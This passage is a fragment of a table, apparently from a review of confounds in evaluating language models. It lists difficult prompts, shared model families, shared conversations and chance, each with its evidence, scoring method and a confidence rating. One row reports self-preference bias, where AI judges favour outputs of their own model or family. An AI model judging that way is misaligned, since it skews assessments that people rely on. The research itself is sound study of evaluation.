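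| Difficult prompts | Lyu and colleagues' 12 matched pairs | answer key | moderate for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards |
| A shared model or family | studies of self-preference | often other AI judges | moderate that the bias exists in some judges, low that it causes much distortion |
| A shared conversation | the essay study | human raters | low to moderate, from one small study of older models |
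| Chance | repeated runs with different seeds, and Su's single case | answer key; reference answers | high that single runs can mislead, but its share of any particular difference is unknown |
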